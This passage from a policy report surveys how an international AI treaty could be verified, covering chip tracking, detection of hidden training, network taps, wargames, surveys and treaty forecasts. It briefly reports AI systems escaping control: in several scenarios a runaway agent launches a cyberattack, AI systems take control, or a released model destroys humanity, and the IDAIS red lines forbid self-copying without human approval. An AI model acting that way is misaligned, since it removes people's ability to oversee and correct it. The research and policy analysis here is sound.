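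Older chips are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data that count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in the total for China and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Further research could probably trace many of these, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million to stay unaccounted for, enough for more than thirty runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once.

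A register also has to stay accurate after chips are sold. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message from a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can't be more than about 1,000 km away. A reply that fast to a server in Malaysia would show that a chip sold to a company there wasn't in Beijing, without revealing what the chip was doing. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this check as highly effective and think governments could introduce it in about a year, though nobody uses it yet to enforce export controls. It works only while a chip is switched on and connected, so a chip in a warehouse or a sealed military network wouldn't reply.

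The server also has to confirm that the reply comes from the right chip. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) proposes identifying each chip by the tiny differences that manufacturing leaves between chips of the same model. The maker would measure each chip before sale, and the server would later request the same measurement from the chip and check both the result and how long the reply took.

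Avellar and Grunewald recommend in-person inspections for the riskiest cases. Inspectors can compare serial numbers with the register, or ask an owner at short notice to send back a few randomly chosen chips. A visit reveals far more than a delay check, but it can still fail. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with smuggling chips to China. The indictment alleges that the men showed inspectors non-working copies, with matching serial-number stickers, of servers that had already left for China, and that one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should at least switch the machines on and check the identity of whoever is showing them around.

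All these checks were designed for American export controls, under which the United States checks that others comply. China would regard the same technology as an American tracking device. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had them. A treaty would have to apply the same checks to American data centres and let Chinese experts examine the equipment.

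### Finding the buildings

Satellites can observe data centres without the host country's permission. Because a data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, Epoch AI could estimate the size of the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia partly from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page gives a similar estimate of 237 MW and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s for a Google site in Nebraska. That estimate also uses regulatory filings and figures for the chips available, and analysts have fewer such documents for China. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the group finds sites through news reports, images and earlier research. Koopmanschap and Barten note that it has looked only for large buildings and has located those housing about 15% of the world's AI chips.

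Satellite images are less reliable for finding smaller data centres. A site with 10,000 H100s usually has large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building of 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same sort of cooling as a hotel or hospital. When the researcher Joshua Clymer tested software that recognises data centres in satellite images, it found every one above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four below that size.

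The 40 MW site in the example should therefore be recognisable if someone looks at the right picture, but searching a whole country is harder. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI acknowledges that it may never hear of some sites below 100 MW and that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who uses the chips inside.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. The largest cluster that could stay unregistered under the MIRI draft has 16 H100s. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that such a cluster draws about 26 kilowatts, including cooling. That is as much as about 20 American homes, and it hardly changes between day and night, whereas most businesses use far less electricity after closing. Only six of the 796 measured buildings in one dataset used electricity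 that steadily. Measurements from the Caltech campus suggest that meters further up the network would detect a load of this size switching on.

Utilities already do something similar. By the early 2010s, illegal cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year at up to 4,000 sites. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount the meters recorded, and cut the theft by more than 80%.

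Chips that share a large factory's power supply don't show up separately in electricity records, so inspectors would have to visit. Parshall finds that in many cases the United States would need around 30,000 visits a year, about as many as its workplace safety agency makes. Inspectors looking for big clusters would have few places to search, because only about fifty American industrial sites use so much power that 20,000 chips might go unnoticed there.

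Parshall's estimates mainly cover private actors cheating in the United States. If the Chinese or American government ran the secret project, it could give inspectors false electricity records. It could also generate its own power, a possibility Parshall leaves for later work. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, several times the power required in the example.

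### Confirming what the chips computed

Inspectors who know where every chip is must still find out what it is being used for. The simplest solution is to switch the chips off and monitor their power supply, but then nobody can use them. A treaty that allowed ordinary commercial use would have to distinguish training from inference, which is running a finished model to answer users.

Training an AI model leaves a trace in a chip's power use, temperature and memory traffic. The chip makes predictions, then works out how to adjust the model's weights, which takes about twice as many operations, and it repeats this cycle thousands of times. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded such readings from nine types of Nvidia chip in 1,404 runs of training, inference and other work. Its software distinguished training from other work with 98.2%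 accuracy. The software was then tested against 20 families of disguise, each time on a family it had never seen. It did well on most, but on the hardest its accuracy was between 43% and 87%. The readings came from the chip's own monitoring software, so the method also needs hardware that stops the owner from falsifying them.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a way to monitor a chip without relying on its owner for the measurements. A sensor was clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200, and software that had learned from a recording of permitted work raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. On the test day it caught all 188 periods of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The weak point is that if the recording is contaminated,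 the monitor can miss hidden training without showing any sign of a fault.

At a rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 29,000 chips would produce about 3,300 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when thousands of chips raised them together, as would happen in a large training run. It is unknown whether this would work, because Kimpson tested one chip with a model of 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the leading models.

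Sensors can show that a chip is probably training, but not which model or with what data. For that, inspectors need records of the work itself. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how two hostile governments could check such records without handing them over:

1. Taps on the data centre's cables copy the traffic between machines.
2. The owner keeps the copy, and the inspectors receive only its hash, which tells them nothing about the contents.
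3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the recorded work at random.
4. The owner loads that work into a sealed set of computers, which check that it matches the hashes and run it again.
5. The sealed computers report only what both sides have agreed to disclose, such as "this was inference with an approved model".

The owner can't rewrite the record afterwards without being detected, because the hashes would no longer match. Only a sample of the work would need to be re-run. If 1% of the recorded work were false, re-running 300 random pieces would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false piece. Neither the United States nor China would have to trust the other's chips, since each would build its own checking devices and they would compare the results. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors, and to use existing parts so that governments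 could install it within weeks or months.

This is a design, which Cankaya calls a working draft. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, he lists basic open questions, including whether the light in a fibre is still strong enough after a tap has split it, and whether factories could make enough taps. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an easier first version that taps only the cables entering and leaving the building. It estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Such a device would miss work done inside the building, at least until someone tried to send the results out.

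Re-running a computation doesn't always give exactly the same answer, because AI chips add up long lists of numbers in varying order and round a little differently each time. Inspectors must therefore accept small differences, and a cheat might be able to hide something within that tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme for the later training of an existing model, in which the checker recomputes only selected blocks and accepts results that are close enough. The scheme was meant for customers who suspect their cloud provider of cutting corners, and a cloud provider is a much weaker opponent than an intelligence service.

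Inspectors must also show that the declared work used all the available computing power, because a matching record proves only that the work happened. If they can explain 95% of what a million chips did, the other 5% equals the full-time work of 50,000 chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* requires at least one of three measures for confidence that checks on inference could slow training substantially: accounting for more than 95% of the computation, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or reducing to below 0.01% the hidden information that could leave in a model's answers. To the author's knowledge, nobody has demonstrated any of these.

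Modern training that uses reinforcement learning is even harder to distinguish from ordinary use. The model spends much of its training time attempting tasks, which involves the same computation as answering customers. A sensor might detect the updates to the model that follow but classify the attempts as ordinary use.

Chips could in principle report their own work in detail. Many already check at startup that their software is genuine and can encrypt data during processing. Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the clearest view of what a chip does. But China would have to trust features designed by Nvidia, and the United States those designed by Huawei. An owner with unlimited time and a good laboratory might also be able to alter the chip itself.

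### What exists and what is still on paper

| Method | What the inspector learns | Stage by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Size and rough power use of large sites | In use |
| Electricity records | Where steady loads are | Utilities use them against theft, but nobody has searched a country for AI chips |
| Delay checks | Roughly where a chip is | Could start within about a year |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers, layout and security | In use for export controls |
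| Power sensors and chip readings | Whether a chip is probably training | Laboratory tests on up to eight chips at once |
| Network taps and re-running | Whether the work matches the declaration | Pilots under construction |
| Secure chip features | Potentially everything the chip does | Partly built in, not trusted between rivals |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever insiders know | Available now, reliability unknown |

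Two companies are setting up or running hardware tests. Amodo, an engineering company, is building a pilot that combines network taps and re-running on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its failures and successes. Both companies hope to supply this technology, so the attacking team's results will be better evidence than the companies' own assurances. Amodo also reports that on 28 July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

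*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the methods most useful for a treaty between rivals generally still need research, while those that governments could use now were made for other purposes, such as helping cloud companies check their customers.

How much the new tools expose also matters, since a state may refuse inspections that would help an enemy attack it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that the tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets. Cankaya's system, if it worked as planned, would largely keep the computing secret, but it would still expose the building, because Cankaya also assumes cameras, guards and occasional visits to check that nobody has tampered with the equipment.

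### An undeclared run

If inspectors had accounted for every declared chip, someone who wanted to train a forbidden model would need 29,000 undeclared ones. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, enough for about 23 such training runs at once. Its low estimate of 290,000 would be enough for ten.

The Chinese government may know about many of the smuggled chips, since many are probably in ordinary commercial data centres, and it could declare them if it got an amnesty. But if China declared 95% of them, the remaining 33,000 could still complete the run. An American inspector would have no good way to tell whether China had declared 95% or all of them, because the estimates differ by more than a million chips.

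The number of chips needed also falls as training becomes more efficient. Parshall estimates that efficiency now triples each year, the rate assumed in the comparison with plutonium. At that rate, the run would fall below 10 MW after 15 months. After two years it would need about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect.

A treaty that also restricted research could slow this down. Parshall assumes an improvement of 50% a year under rules like MIRI's. At that rate, training the same model two years later would still take about 13,000 chips and 18 MW, and the power needed would not fall below 10 MW for nearly three and a half years.

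| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Chips needed after two years | Power after two years | Time until the run needs less than 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29,000 | 40 MW | Never |
| 1.5-fold (research restricted) | 13,000 | 18 MW | 3 years 5 months |
| 3-fold (present rate) | 3,200 | 4.5 MW | 1 year 3 months |

Training efficiency may already be improving more than threefold a year. If its improvement had sped up about twofold, as METR measured for overall progress at Anthropic, efficiency would improve ninefold a year, and about 360 chips would be enough after two years. METR didn't measure efficiency separately, so this is not a forecast, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumed rate.

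Better methods help honest developers too. If the cap stayed at 10²⁶ FLOP, in two years a company could legally train a model as capable as one that would take 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. To keep legal models from becoming more capable, the parties would have to lower the cap to about 10²⁵ FLOP within two years and continue lowering it after that. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under inspection. At the 10²⁵ cap, inspectors would have to examine about 720 randomly chosen chips per million, instead of 80, to have the same chance of finding one used in a prohibited training run.

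A cheat could also train for longer. Parshall calculates that 20,000 H100s could complete a run ten times larger, of 10²⁷ FLOP, in two years. A run that long is usually a mistake in an open race, because a rival who starts later with better chips and methods finishes first. Under a treaty that slowed everyone else, the cheat would lose much less by taking so long. But the project would have to stay secret for two years.

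Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail. Tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones should still work as the cap falls. They think sites with more than about 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, but they can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

### People who might talk

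People who work on secret projects sometimes report them. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden training run and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it that year is 87%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the overall chance falls to 18%. A treaty could try to raise it by offering whistleblowers rewards and asylum. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests copying the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines it collects and has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers' families.

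Whistleblower programmes are among the few measures that governments could set up almost at once, but nobody knows how well they would work where staff are loyal or frightened. A Chinese or Russian engineer who reported a state project to foreigners would risk prison or worse, while an American bank clerk who reports fraud risks a career. The Soviet germ weapons programme had a huge staff, yet Western governments learned its true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, more than fifteen years after it began to expand. Britain kept its Second World War code-breaking secret until the 1970s, although thousands of people had taken part in it.

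### Rules that are harder to check

A ban on certain kinds of AI research would be harder to check than a cap on training, which at least involves large numbers of machines. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of those methods with fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in big ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to find out which are worth using, and a cap on training would make that step riskier.

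Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such a ban. Inspectors could work full-time inside former AI laboratories, as they have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An AI system could read a company's code and report only suspected violations. Inspectors could also interview the researchers who matter, perhaps tens of thousands of people. Scher guesses that a credible ban would cut research on frontier models to between 1% and 10% of its former level, because most people obey the law and investors would leave. That could slow progress greatly without proving that any particular government was complying. It would also work less well once AI systems do most of the research, since a copy of a program is much harder to track than a well-known scientist.

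Rules on military use are hard to check because one model can serve both civilians and soldiers. Cankaya considers secret use of a permitted model for a forbidden purpose the hardest violation for his system to catch. In theory, re-running a sample of the work would reveal it, because the inspectors' sealed computers could read what the model was asked. But an army would have to let its classified messages pass through that system, and it's hard to imagine the Pentagon or the Chinese military agreeing.

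A promise to keep a human in control of a weapon is even harder to check. Inspectors could see whether a drone has a radio link and a button for approving an attack, but an engineer could change the software the next day so that the drone no longer waited for the button. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armies keep a sealed record of every attack, including the operator's commands, and deposit a hash of it with an international body. If anyone questioned an attack, the army could produce the record and show that it hadn't changed. This would prove that somebody pressed the button, but not that the person had time to think or felt free to refuse. The army would also have to be willing to open its records after a disputed strike, when it would have the most reason to keep them closed.

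Rules on testing would be moderately hard to check. A treaty might require developers to test each new model, before release, for its ability to help people make biological weapons. Baker and colleagues point out that once inspectors can establish which model, data and code a company used, they can run whatever tests the parties agree on. The remaining difficulty is scientific, because even an honestly run test might not show how dangerous the model is.

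### How likely is detection, and how soon could checks begin?

MIRI's researchers are the most confident. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the agreement they propose would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments put it into effect today, though they admit that the political will doesn't exist and that progress in AI could make the agreement less effective. Their confidence depends on gathering most chips into monitored sites and shutting them down if nothing else works.

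*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examined several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. According to IAPS, a think tank that contributed to the report, these assumptions were meant to make the conclusions more robust.

Estimates of preparation time differ mainly because they cover different things. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start human intelligence work in less than a year, and Avellar and Grunewald expect the same of location checks. Cankaya's estimate of weeks or months is for installing equipment that engineers still have to finish and test. Baker and colleagues say the technical methods need significant progress first and give no date for them. A treaty signed in early 2027 could therefore begin with registers, satellites and visits, but without a trustworthy way to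 see what the chips were computing.

Several imperfect detection methods may together deter violations. If satellites had a 50% chance of revealing a secret run, electricity records 40% and insiders 30%, and these chances were independent, the chance that at least one would reveal it would be 79%. That would alarm a private company. A government could reduce the chance of detection, because it would control the electricity records and could imprison the insiders. If only the satellites worked, the chance would fall to 50%.

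Whether a 50% chance of detection is enough to deter cheating depends on what the state hopes to gain. In the earlier invented example, a state gained 4 by cheating undetected and lost 6 if caught, so a 40% chance of detection was enough. If the state instead expected a secret model to give it lasting military superiority, worth 40, inspectors would need an 87% chance of catching it before the model was finished.

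## Simulations, opinion surveys and forecasts of cooperation

How good inspections must be depends on how much leaders want to win the AI race and how much they fear the dangers of AI. Researchers can't run experiments on leaders, so they have asked former officials to play leaders in games, paid students to face similar choices, polled citizens and scientists, and collected probability estimates from forecasters. Nearly all of this work is about the United States and China, and Russia hardly appears in it.

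### Games about an AI race

In the tabletop game Intelligence Rising, teams compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any task better, faster and more cheaply than a person. Each team divides limited resources between making its AI stronger and making it safer. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, which the moderator said made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. He also warned the players that disaster would eventually happen if nobody put resources into safety research. The teams distrusted one another and kept racing. In the game's 2027, one team released a model without knowing whether it was safe, and the model wiped out humanity.

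In other games, players did reach international agreements, though these were often fragile, according to facilitators looking back on 43 games over four years. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. These are the facilitators' impressions, so they don't measure how often players cooperate.

The game's designers believe that very powerful AI is a few years away and probably dangerous, and they wrote the rules to reflect that. A catastrophic ending is therefore no evidence about the real danger. The players' behaviour is more informative, because they kept racing after the moderator had told them where it would lead, although they had only a game to lose.

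RAND, an American research institute, runs a series of exercises in which players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the American president in a crisis. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours. Each run lasts two hours, which works out to about 13 players per run.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. The players first learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has reached AGI and asks for government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or obstruct China's. Those who worried more about the danger to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage in exchange for an understanding with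 China. All the players had American roles, so no one had to decide on China's behalf whether to accept.

In another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, the committee faces a large cyberattack of unknown origin. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found in *Infinite Potential* that, over four runs, identifying the attacker was key to the international response. An incident channel could help identify the attacker. If Beijing used it to say that the attacker was a Chinese company's runaway agent, Washington would have an explanation other than war, but would still have to decide whether to believe it.

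Two runs of a different exercise, AI Futures, suggest that it matters which country wants the agreement. In the first, a competent American government that feared AI led an international pause that held. In the second, China had the same fears and competence, while the American players behaved as they expected the real government and companies to behave. China could not get a deal. It had little to offer a country with far more compute, and even friendly states such as Brazil were afraid to back it against the United States. By the end, AI systems had taken control. One participant thought that China could have played more aggressively, but it had little time to act because the game began only about nine months before superintelligence. Two games are weak evidence, but the result fits Stafford and Trager's model, in which an agreement depends on what the laggard can offer the leader.

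The US government has held such exercises too. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that he began a planning process in 2022 in which officials played the opposing roles of the United States and China in the White House Situation Room. The details are classified, and Sullivan won't say how the exercises ended.

### Experiments with money

Players in laboratory experiments can at least lose real money. In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues gave €40 each to 180 students in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, each student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, they lost it all with a probability that the researchers varied.

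| Chance of losing everything if the fund falls short | Average left if nobody pays | Left if everyone pays a fair share | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

As in the race models, people cooperated only when they thought disaster was likely. But even when the chance of disaster was 90%, half the groups failed, although everyone paying a fair share would have left each player with five times as much as paying nothing. Some players paid less than their share and hoped others would make up the difference.

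Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran a similar game in 2012. When groups knew exactly how much they had to contribute to prevent a disaster, most of them contributed enough. When they knew only a range, cooperation collapsed, because each player could hope that the true figure was low. AI is closer to the second case. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before its makers lose control of it, and each government can assume that the next model is still safe. A treaty can set a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, but the parties still won't know whether the danger begins there.

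A third experiment is more encouraging. Masaki Aoyagi, V. Bhaskar and Guillaume Fréchette (2019) had students play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly with the same partner. Some saw exactly what their partner had done, while others saw only an unreliable signal. Cooperation survived in every version, because players with poor information became more willing to overlook a bad sign. Inspectors with imperfect sensors might therefore be good enough, provided governments were equally patient. Patience would be harder for governments, however. A student who forgives a cheat loses a little money and can retaliate in the next round, whereas a government might fear that one secret model would end the contest. None of the three experiments tested the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's model, which is that inspections can expose secrets an enemy could use.

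### Public opinion in the United States, China and Russia

The best comparison of American and Chinese opinion comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,036 in China and 2,012 in the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented AI rules. The rules varied randomly and independently in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. This let the researchers work out how much each feature affected people's choices.

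| Feature of the rule | Chinese respondents | American respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or innovation first | Leaned towards safety, but possibly by chance | Clearly preferred safety |
| Government or companies in charge | Preferred government | Preferred government |
| National or international | Preferred national | No clear preference |

People in the other five countries (Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa) preferred international rules. Across all seven countries, people chose a rule that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than one that put innovation first. Making a rule international increased how often people chose it by only about a quarter as much. The preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in workplaces or policing.

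People in the United States and China, the two countries whose agreement matters most, were the least keen on international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this pattern with trade and environmental politics, where public preferences also reflect a country's competitive position. But the survey questions didn't cover a treaty between the United States and China, or inspectors. An American with no preference between national and international rules might have welcomed a cap that China also had to obey, or rejected one that let Chinese inspectors into the United States.

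Other American surveys have the same gap. In spring 2025 Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, but it did not tell respondents whether China would slow down too. That information could change their answers considerably. In two survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when told that other countries were developing them. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey in nine countries, suggests that many Americans see no conflict between military AI and international rules. On scales from 1 to 7, they averaged 5.09 for confidence in international rules and cooperation, and 4.88 for how appropriate they found various military uses of AI, such as identifying targets for air strikes.

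An obvious next step would be to survey Americans and Chinese about the same limit on AI training, randomly varying whether the other country accepts the limit and whether foreign inspectors check compliance. Nobody seems to have published such a study.

Chinese answers are also harder to trust. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) found that direct questions overstated support for the Chinese government by about 25 percentage points. They used a list experiment, in which half the respondents see a few harmless statements, the other half see the same statements plus a sensitive one, and everyone says only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without any individual having to admit it. Comparing invented rules is less risky than criticising the government, though, and Chinese officials often call for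 international AI governance, so the respondents who preferred national rules were not just repeating the official line.

There is less evidence on whether the Chinese public would support slowing AI development. In April 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, a Beijing institute led by the scientist Yi Zeng polled several hundred people online. Only about a quarter supported the pause, but around nine in ten wanted a safety framework for large models. The respondents were probably more interested in AI than most people. No survey of Russians on an AI treaty seems to have been published.

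Public opinion could block a treaty more easily in the United States than in China or Russia. The Senate must approve treaties by a two-thirds majority, so 34 senators can defeat one, although a president can make a less formal agreement without the Senate. Legislatures in China and Russia also ratify major treaties, but they are very unlikely to defy Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin. A survey of a few dozen senior officials in each capital would be more useful than one of thousands of citizens, but the officials might not answer honestly.

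### What scientists and policy specialists accept

AI researchers trust international bodies more than the American public does. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports on 524 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Their average trust in the UN to shape AI in the public interest was 1.74 on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal), compared with 1.06 for the American public. The researchers answered in 2019, before chatbots made AI a matter of national rivalry, and might answer differently now.

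Policy specialists mostly support narrow cooperation. Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, argues that Chinese models will soon be as dangerous as American ones, but it is sceptical of a "chips for safety" bargain in which the United States would relax export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It says the 2024 Geneva talks achieved little because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also favours practical cooperation alongside competition. These are two published opinions, and an official who privately wanted a much larger deal, or none, might not say so in print.

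Chinese and Western scientists have gone further in joint statements. Since October 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) have brought together researchers including Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* reported that in Beijing in March 2024 they agreed on "red lines" that AI systems should never cross. For example, AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, or help people build weapons of mass destruction. In Venice that September, the group called AI safety a global public good, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists addressed AI systems that escape human control and urged international cooperation, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together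 senior scientists from around the world*.

The fifth statement, from London in April 2026, is mainly about criminals and terrorists. It warns that within a year, people with very few resources will have some of the hacking abilities that only states have had, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The full text, which Tsinghua University also published, contains these requests among others:

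- governments should share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks with one another, including across the American–Chinese divide;
- each leading AI country should build its own capacity to test models for help with hacking and biological weapons;
- governments and developers should agree on a level of hacking ability that triggers tests before release and possibly a delay, and give this legal force;
- countries should coordinate on mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

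The signatories wanted rivals to share incident warnings but didn't ask them to exchange test results, chip counts or training methods, and they proposed no cap on training. Those positions are close to what the two governments have begun to discuss. The scientists went further than their governments by calling delays particularly important for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights after release. Such delays would mostly affect Chinese companies, so this request is better evidence of what the Chinese signatories believe than a general call for cooperation would be.

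Some of these scientists may have some influence. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan are among the leaders of CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. But the same people appear repeatedly. Yao and Zeng signed NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. Xue helped plan *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), an agenda for research on assessing AI risks, building safer systems and controlling them in use. Tsinghua University reported that Xue also spoke in the US Capitol in April 2026, at a meeting chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders. The many statements are therefore mostly evidence about one well-connected group. MIRI, which wants a treaty, collected encouraging remarks, and a collection of discouraging ones might be just as long.

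Still, the Chinese government lets these scientists sign such statements abroad and has given some of them official roles, which it would probably not do if it found their views unacceptable. It has also let Moonshot and others keep releasing model weights.

### The odds of a treaty

On forecasting platforms, people estimate the probability of a precisely worded event and are scored once the outcome is known. Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) covers any treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". A related question was whether the two countries would sign such a treaty.

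| What the forecasters had to predict | Date of the forecast | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries sign a treaty | January 2025 | 35% | 59% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | July 2025 | 19% | 30% |
| Both countries are party to a treaty | August 2025 | 16% | 25% |

For 2040, the forecast was 71% for signing and 40% for joining. One reason for the gap may be that signing is easier than joining. The United States and China both signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests in 1996, but neither has ratified it. Few people made these forecasts. Metaculus had 19 forecasters on the signing question, and Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures* shows 22 on the joining question in August. With so few, two or three people changing their minds can move the result by several points. The forecasts are also more than a year old, so they predate the 2026 summits.

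The August figures imply a roughly 4% chance of a treaty each year until 2030, and only about 2% a year in the following five years. Perhaps the forecasters thought that AI would force a decision before 2030, and that a treaty would be unlikely if there was none by then.

A treaty that only required yearly reports would count as a yes, because it "monitors" development, but the principle on nuclear weapons that the two countries accepted in Lima and their planned incident channel don't count, because neither is a treaty. These odds are therefore for something firmer than anything agreed so far, though possibly much weaker than a cap on training. Similarly, a machine-written forecast on Mantic in May 2026 put the odds of vague joint language on AI safety well above the odds of a formal joint document with specific content. In September the two governments published matching sentences about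 a dialogue and a channel, but no such document.

Many people expect that only a disaster would bring the two countries together. One estimate, based on five groups of earlier agreements, is that an AI agreement would be signed about four years after a sudden rise in alarm among decision-makers, with a 90% range of two to eight years. If the alarm came in 2027, the most likely signing date would be around 2031, too late for the 2030 forecasts. On the Metaculus page, 34 forecasters also gave a 78% chance that the policy response would be insufficient if AI killed more than a million people before 2050.

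Forecasters have hardly any precedents to learn from. Election forecasters can study hundreds of past elections, but the United States and China have never agreed on a binding limit on each other's weapons, and the few treaties between Washington and Moscow date from a different kind of rivalry. Good forecasters can allow for this by avoiding extreme odds, so the 16% figure may partly reflect how little anyone knows.

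### Where the evidence conflicts

Across the games, experiments and surveys, people who think the danger is greater are more willing to accept restraint. Lundgren and Tallberg found this among ordinary citizens, and Predd and colleagues found it among people playing senior officials. This doesn't mean that frightening people would produce a treaty. People who already favour restraint may be more ready to believe that AI is dangerous, and in Milinski's experiment only half the groups cooperated enough to avoid a 90% chance of ruin.

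The clearest conflict is that Americans tell pollsters they strongly prefer safety to innovation, yet forecasters gave a treaty less than a one-in-five chance by 2030. Both can be right if the government doesn't follow public opinion, or if people want safety but would refuse the inspections it requires. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, more education and professional jobs, who have more influence on policy, cared less about putting safety first.

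Chinese scientists ask for coordination between countries, while the Chinese public prefers national rules. An agreement under which each country tests its own models and warns the other about attacks could satisfy both groups, since each country would keep its own rules and share only the warnings.

The optimistic AI Futures game is easier to reconcile with the forecasts. Its premise was an American president who wanted a pause, while the forecasters had to consider how likely such a president was. If such a president would get a treaty three times out of four, and no other president would, then a 16% chance of a treaty by 2030 would mean a 21% chance of having such a president in time.
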